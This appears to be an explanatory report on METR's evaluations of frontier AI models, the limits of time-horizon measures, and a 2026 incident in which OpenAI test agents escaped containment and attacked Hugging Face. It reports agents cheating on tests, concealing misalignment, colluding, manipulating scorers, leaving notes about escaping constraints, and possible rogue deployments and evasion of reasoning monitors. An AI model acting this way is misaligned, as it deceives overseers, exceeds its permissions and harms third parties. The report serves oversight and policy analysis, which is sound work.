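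METR found some reassurance in the cheating, because Sol's cheating and concealment of misbehaviour had been fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected some incidents itself and told METR about them. METR thought this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. METR gave OpenAI credit for not training Sol against its written reasoning, which could have taught the model to hide its intentions, and for extensively monitoring Sol's use inside the company.

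Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* was sceptical of such reassurance. It also criticised OpenAI's advice that users should supervise the agent's work, because many users would not recognise a mistake until the damage was done, and not having to supervise an agent is much of its appeal. Readers also can't infer how many incidents OpenAI missed from the number it caught, so a high count could mean good detection, a badly behaved model or both. METR acknowledged that a fall in visible misbehaviour could be bad news, because future models might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents at OpenAI, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

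### Other reasons for a low score

A model can also score too low because the evaluator has not elicited its full ability. METR tries out scaffolds on its practice tasks, but it can't try every possible one. The setup also affected the results when METR moved from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, which AISI developed. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o's and o3's scores across the tasks differed significantly between the two systems. On the enlarged suite, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons in both.

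These differences are encouragingly small compared with the intervals. But METR was comparing two general-purpose setups of its own, so the results don't show how much a scaffold built by a well-funded team for one model might add. For Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold and a version of the model it called "railfree". That version presumably had fewer safeguards, which would help METR tell whether the model was refusing a task or couldn't do it.

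A token budget that is too small has a similar effect. METR checks whether each agent had enough tokens, but newer models may be able to use far more than the five million that were enough for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a newsletter article, describes METR's expenditure horizon, the cost above which an agent becomes more expensive than a person at solving the same problem. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project to train a language model as fast as possible. People had achieved improvements of about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. Given up to $10,000 of computing, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of 1 to 1.5%, with expenditure horizons in the low thousands of dollars.

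Extra spending therefore did almost nothing for the older models but helped the newer ones considerably. An evaluator who keeps a spending limit that was generous for last year's models may underestimate newer models by a growing margin. A developer that uses agents for its own research has a strong incentive to keep spending as long as the results are worth the cost.

Broken tasks are harder to notice, because a task that nobody could pass produces the same result as one that is too difficult for the model. While preparing Time Horizon 1.1, METR removed 15 of its original tasks and revised 53. Some revisions corrected only the human time, but 40 changed the task's definition. METR generally made these changes because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to exploit or the scoring contained errors.

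Faulty tasks matter more as a model nears the tests' ceiling, because they account for a larger share of its failures. Suppose that three of the 31 long tasks are impossible to pass. A model that can solve 30% of the other 28 will fail about 20 of them plus the three broken ones, so about one failure in eight comes from a broken task. A model that can solve 90% will fail only about three sound tasks plus the three broken ones, so an evaluator who treats every failure as evidence of inability will be wrong about half of them.

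Finally, the model might fail on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI system's review of GPT-5's written reasoning. The review found many cases of cheating, but it helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR later used similar checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

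METR again had access to the raw reasoning for Sol, which reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. This is a concern because a model has to know or suspect that it is being tested before it can fail strategically. But Sol also cheated to raise its score, which is some evidence that it wasn't deliberately underperforming, at least on the tasks where it cheated. METR cautioned that an ordinary evaluation before release can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading a developer's monitoring, because establishing this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

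### Training on similar tasks

A score can also be too high if a developer has trained its model on the test tasks or similar ones. About 15% of Time Horizon 1.1 is public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. METR recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, and most changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, training a small language model to chat, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at other tasks that, like these, involve making something work as well as possible. METR's note therefore treats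 the scores as probably genuine and the drop as an illustration of how much a few tasks can affect a horizon.

Inflated scores are less of a problem for an inability argument than deflated ones, because they make a model look more capable than it is, which causes a false alarm rather than false reassurance. But inflated scores can also cause false reassurance when an evaluator compares a new model with older ones, as METR did for Sol. If training on similar tasks has inflated the older models' scores, a new model that gets the same score without such training is more capable than they are, and the comparison would make it look safer than it is.

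### What METR used for Claude Opus 5.5

By September 2026, METR was evaluating Anthropic's models using a few difficult tasks and information from the company. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and what METR already knew about trends and earlier models, and supplemented this with a small number of its own tests.

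Three weeks later, METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. These questions bear more directly on the danger than the question of full automation does. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a version of the training contest with extra constraints. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning using rated arguments.

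A speedrun is harder to saturate than a task with a pass mark, because an agent can keep looking for a faster method after beating the previous one. But the result is harder for METR to interpret than a time horizon, which at least expresses ability in hours of human work. There is no agreed way to convert a 2% faster training run into an effect on a whole company's research, and no known speedrun result separates safe models from dangerous ones.

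Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 judged the model's research abilities to be equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 and still far from replacing the company's scientists and engineers. It said that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this. But METR said its work was not meant to verify claims about any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and external testing is weak support if the testers were not checking the threshold. Six weeks after the system card, METR published its estimate, based on much better access, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

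The speedrun could still distinguish between models. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong speedrun performance and Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and an interview. It was harder to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. METR thought this was unlikely but was uncertain, and it referred readers to the assessment it had made from inside the company for a broader view.

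## How have the safety judgements based on time horizons held up?

METR published its judgement about OpenAI on 19 November 2025, so the six months it covered ended on 19 May 2026. METR had made two claims, either of which could have been right even if the other was wrong. It forecast how far time horizons would rise, and it concluded that agents below the forecast level would neither speed up AI research tenfold nor replicate on their own.

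### The forecast

METR projected only a 2.5% chance that OpenAI would have a model with a horizon above 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It then added a further margin and set its limit at 20 hours. The table shows METR's later measurements of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

| Model | Developer | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | Released December 2025 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
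| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | Released February 2026 | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Evaluation published June 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Released February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic | Estimate published May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex reached just under half of the April figure. Their scores are also close to the trend after adjusting for the change of task suite. METR made the forecast with its original suite but measured these models with the larger one, which had raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. If the larger suite had the same effect on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that model's horizon would rise from 2 hours 42 minutes to about 4 hours 10 minutes. Three months of growth at a four-month doubling time would then give seven hours.

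The evidence is thinner for the end of the period. In May, METR listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon and warned readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The forecast also covered OpenAI's unreleased models, and METR had assumed that OpenAI might have a model 60 days before release. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, 60 days after 27 April, so by METR's assumption Sol probably belongs to the period.

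Sol's standard estimate of 11.3 hours is below both figures, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and excluding runs with cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours. The forecast therefore held for the OpenAI models that METR could measure well, but METR could not reliably measure Sol, the model that tests the forecast most severely.

Anthropic's models had longer horizons. In February, Opus 4.6 was within an hour and a half of the limit projected for OpenAI in April. By May, the estimate for Mythos Preview was above that limit, and its interval included values well above 20 hours. METR had made no forecast about Anthropic, so these results don't count against its projection. But the November report would have misled anyone who applied its limit to AI in general, because METR had calculated the growth rate from OpenAI's models alone and Anthropic soon took the lead.

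A time horizon above 20 hours would not show that a model was dangerous. If Mythos Preview's horizon was above 20 hours and it still could not replicate itself, METR's limit was cautious. But nobody can tell from the model's ordinary behaviour whether it could replicate, because a model that was able to might never try.

### The conclusion about threats

METR's conclusion about AI research looks right for OpenAI. Even in September 2026, four months after the period ended, the work OpenAI's agents were doing would at most have quadrupled its researchers' output, well short of METR's threshold of a tenfold speed-up.

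There is also no public report of an OpenAI agent replicating independently in those six months. This is only weak evidence that METR's judgement was right. Suppose METR had put the risk of a takeover in that period at 1% and a critic had put it at 10%. METR would have given a 99% chance of no takeover and the critic 90%, so the outcome favours METR by a factor of only 1.1. Judgements that a rare disaster is unlikely will nearly always appear to have been right, even when they were badly reasoned.

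Developers may also leave incidents unreported even when they identify them, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. It cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while", and a Reuters report of an agent that left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting free of OpenAI's internal constraints. Neither example involved replication, but both became public only because people inside the company disclosed them.

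### Unauthorised agents inside four companies

METR published a more direct assessment on the day the six months ended. For its Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", defined as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

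The agents' motives were mostly short-term. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

A rogue deployment is much easier for agents than rogue replication, because they already run on the company's computers at its expense and only have to do some of that work without its knowledge or approval. A company that discovers a rogue deployment can switch off its own machines, but nobody controls all the machines when copies are spread across many providers.

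METR's finding is therefore compatible with its November conclusion that replication was out of reach. But it weakens the assumption that a takeover would require either replication or automated research. Agents running unnoticed inside an AI company might interfere with its monitoring, or with the training of its next model, without paying for their own servers. METR said in November that its assessment excluded this kind of sabotage, so the later finding mainly addresses that omission.

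METR based the reassuring half of the finding partly on agents' weakness at stealth and strategic judgement, and partly on companies' ability to catch them. It did not say that agents lacked the programming skill for a large rogue deployment. The most capable models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a company that monitored the reasoning had a good chance of seeing a plan. This protection could disappear if models learned to plan without writing, even if their time horizons stayed the same.

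### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a report on the attack in August, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a joint analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

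Greenblatt and the other outside investigators found that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately helped each other cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and roughly 5% came from Sol.

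The agents appeared to be trying to do well on the test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they kept working together after finding the answers, to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might detect the cheating. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

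METR's task suites leave out settings like this one, in which agents worked together for days against a real organisation's live systems. The incident does not give a success rate, since hundreds of agents were trying many things and most of their ideas may have failed, but for an inability argument it matters more that the attack worked at all.

The agents also accomplished together what none of them could have done alone. Some of their projects outlasted any single agent's run, with later agents continuing from what earlier ones had learned. Suppose, for example, each of 700 agents has an independent 0.5% chance of making a crucial discovery. The chance that at least one of them makes it is 97% (1 − 0.995^700). If the agents can't communicate, only three or four of them will benefit on average, but if they can, all 700 will benefit once one of them makes the discovery. An evaluator testing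 one agent at a time would see a 0.5% success rate. METR's time horizons come from agents working alone, so they would not reflect this effect.

The incident was not rogue replication, because OpenAI had started the agents and was supplying their computing power, so they had no need to earn money or find somewhere else to run. Greenblatt also reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since their main concern was an automatic scorer. The attack therefore doesn't show how well they could have hidden from a human investigation, which METR had judged to be beyond the agents of February and March.

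The date does not count clearly against METR's forecast either, because the attack came almost two months after the six-month forecast period ended. But the main model may have been in development earlier. OpenAI has said that agents were already coordinating without permission during training in May. If the model existed before 19 May, METR's forecast covered it. That would still not refute the conclusion about replication, but it would mean that the forecast period included an agent capable of a serious real-world attack, which the conclusion did not address.

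A more recent judgement by METR looks worse in hindsight. When it evaluated Sol in June, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model cheated, and thought OpenAI would probably notice if something worse were happening. The period covered by the investigation began 11 days after METR published this. OpenAI's teams had noticed agents taking unexpected actions and breaking out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios, but this did not prevent the attack in July.

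The outside investigation also had important limits. OpenAI defined the period it covered, and Greenblatt notes that the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure continued after 13 July. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the breach. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. They relied heavily on AI agents to review this material, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the investigators did not think that agent had deceived them, but had no way to be sure.

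### How alarming was it?

One sceptical reading is that OpenAI's test setup was mostly to blame. Junade Ali, a security expert quoted in Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had given an agent built for offensive cybersecurity indirect access to the internet, and that it escaped while trying to cheat on a benchmark. On this view, the agents were doing the sort of work the test called for, but outside the test environment, and the obvious remedy is better isolation.

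Cotra called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments. Companies can strengthen the barriers, she told Axios, but agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. Ali and Cotra could both be right. Better isolation might well have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have been willing to attack a third party for a score.

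Cotra's wider assessment was much more alarming. She wrote in August that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover that would begin with control of the AI company itself. She later explained that within six months, agents would probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment. To lead to a takeover, the deployment would then have to weaken the company's monitoring, draw in newer and more capable models, and gain influence as people handed over more of the company's work.

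The disagreement is largely about how easily the agents' aims could change. Cotra's path to takeover requires agents that keep a hidden operation going after the test is over, and an agent that cares only about its test score has no reason to do that. But some agents in July deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. That is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score, although the information was still meant to help the group cheat on the test. There is no agreed scale from cheating to takeover, so "more than half of the way" is not a measurement. The prediction about rogue deployments is easier to check, and its six-month period ends in early 2027.

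*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, falls between the two readings. The institute grades loss of control in five levels, starting at Level 0 for normal operation. It put the incidents at Level 2, citing documented behaviour such as deception and acquiring resources without authorisation.

A US Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing entitled "Rogue AI" on 30 September. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley asked whether developers should have to pay for damage their systems cause.

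*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) covered the attack, patterns in agents' behaviour across the industry, and ways to anticipate further incidents. Painter, METR's president, told the subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems doing. The argument in the November 2025 report, by contrast, was based mainly on what a model failed to do in tests. Incident records show what agents will do without being asked, which a time horizon cannot measure, but they include only what somebody noticed and disclosed.

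Another witness, the former OpenAI forecaster Kokotajlo (2026), said in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that a company that had automated its AI research would have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and that people at the company would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance of this kind of automation by the end of 2028. The concern connects the two threats that METR had assessed separately, because automating research would also give agents far more opportunity to act without anyone understanding what they were doing.

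### From single models to whole companies

In a January 2025 post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that testing models before public release was not an adequate way to manage their risks, because models can be dangerous before they are released. The July attack is a clear example, since the model most involved in it had not been released. Even when an evaluator gets early access, its findings can take weeks to be published. METR made its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, 47 days later.

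METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying the developer as a whole, including its internal incidents, its control over its agents and the effect of AI on its research. METR has done two such studies, the four-company study in February and March and its work at Anthropic from August to October. METR considers periodic assessments much more promising for judging risks from misaligned AI than assessments of one model at its release.

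The main gain is that an evaluator no longer has to prove a model lacks an ability. Even if a company has agents that could start a rogue deployment, the evaluator can assess whether the company's monitoring would catch them and its staff could shut them down. The evaluator can also look at several models and thousands of copies working together, as in July, and at models the company may never release. METR said the depth of its access in February and March let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

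This takes far more work. METR spent about 27 person-weeks at Anthropic, mostly on the single question of research acceleration, but had only ten business days to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. Donors have to cover the cost, and in August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets also becomes a more attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models. METR believed neither incident exposed sensitive information.

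The companies still have considerable control over what the public learns, and the terms vary. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about Sol. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic heavily redacted the later study of research acceleration, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

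Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives evaluators deep access and has them publish reasoned conclusions because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Readers get a judgement based on much better evidence than in November 2025, but they can check less of it. In 2025, anyone could redo METR's arithmetic, question its 20-hour limit and later compare the forecast with measurements.

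Periodic assessments can also miss what happens between them. METR's first exercise covered the period up to March, the attack on Hugging Face came in July, and work on the second exercise began on 12 August. If horizons doubled every four months, they would have more than doubled between the end of March and then. The second exercise was also at Anthropic, while the attack came from OpenAI's agents.

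More frequent assessments would help only if evaluators knew how to interpret the results. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is still too immature for outsiders simply to verify companies' safety claims, because companies rarely make claims clear enough to confirm or refute and no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. She considers it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, whereas METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max tried to do so for six months.
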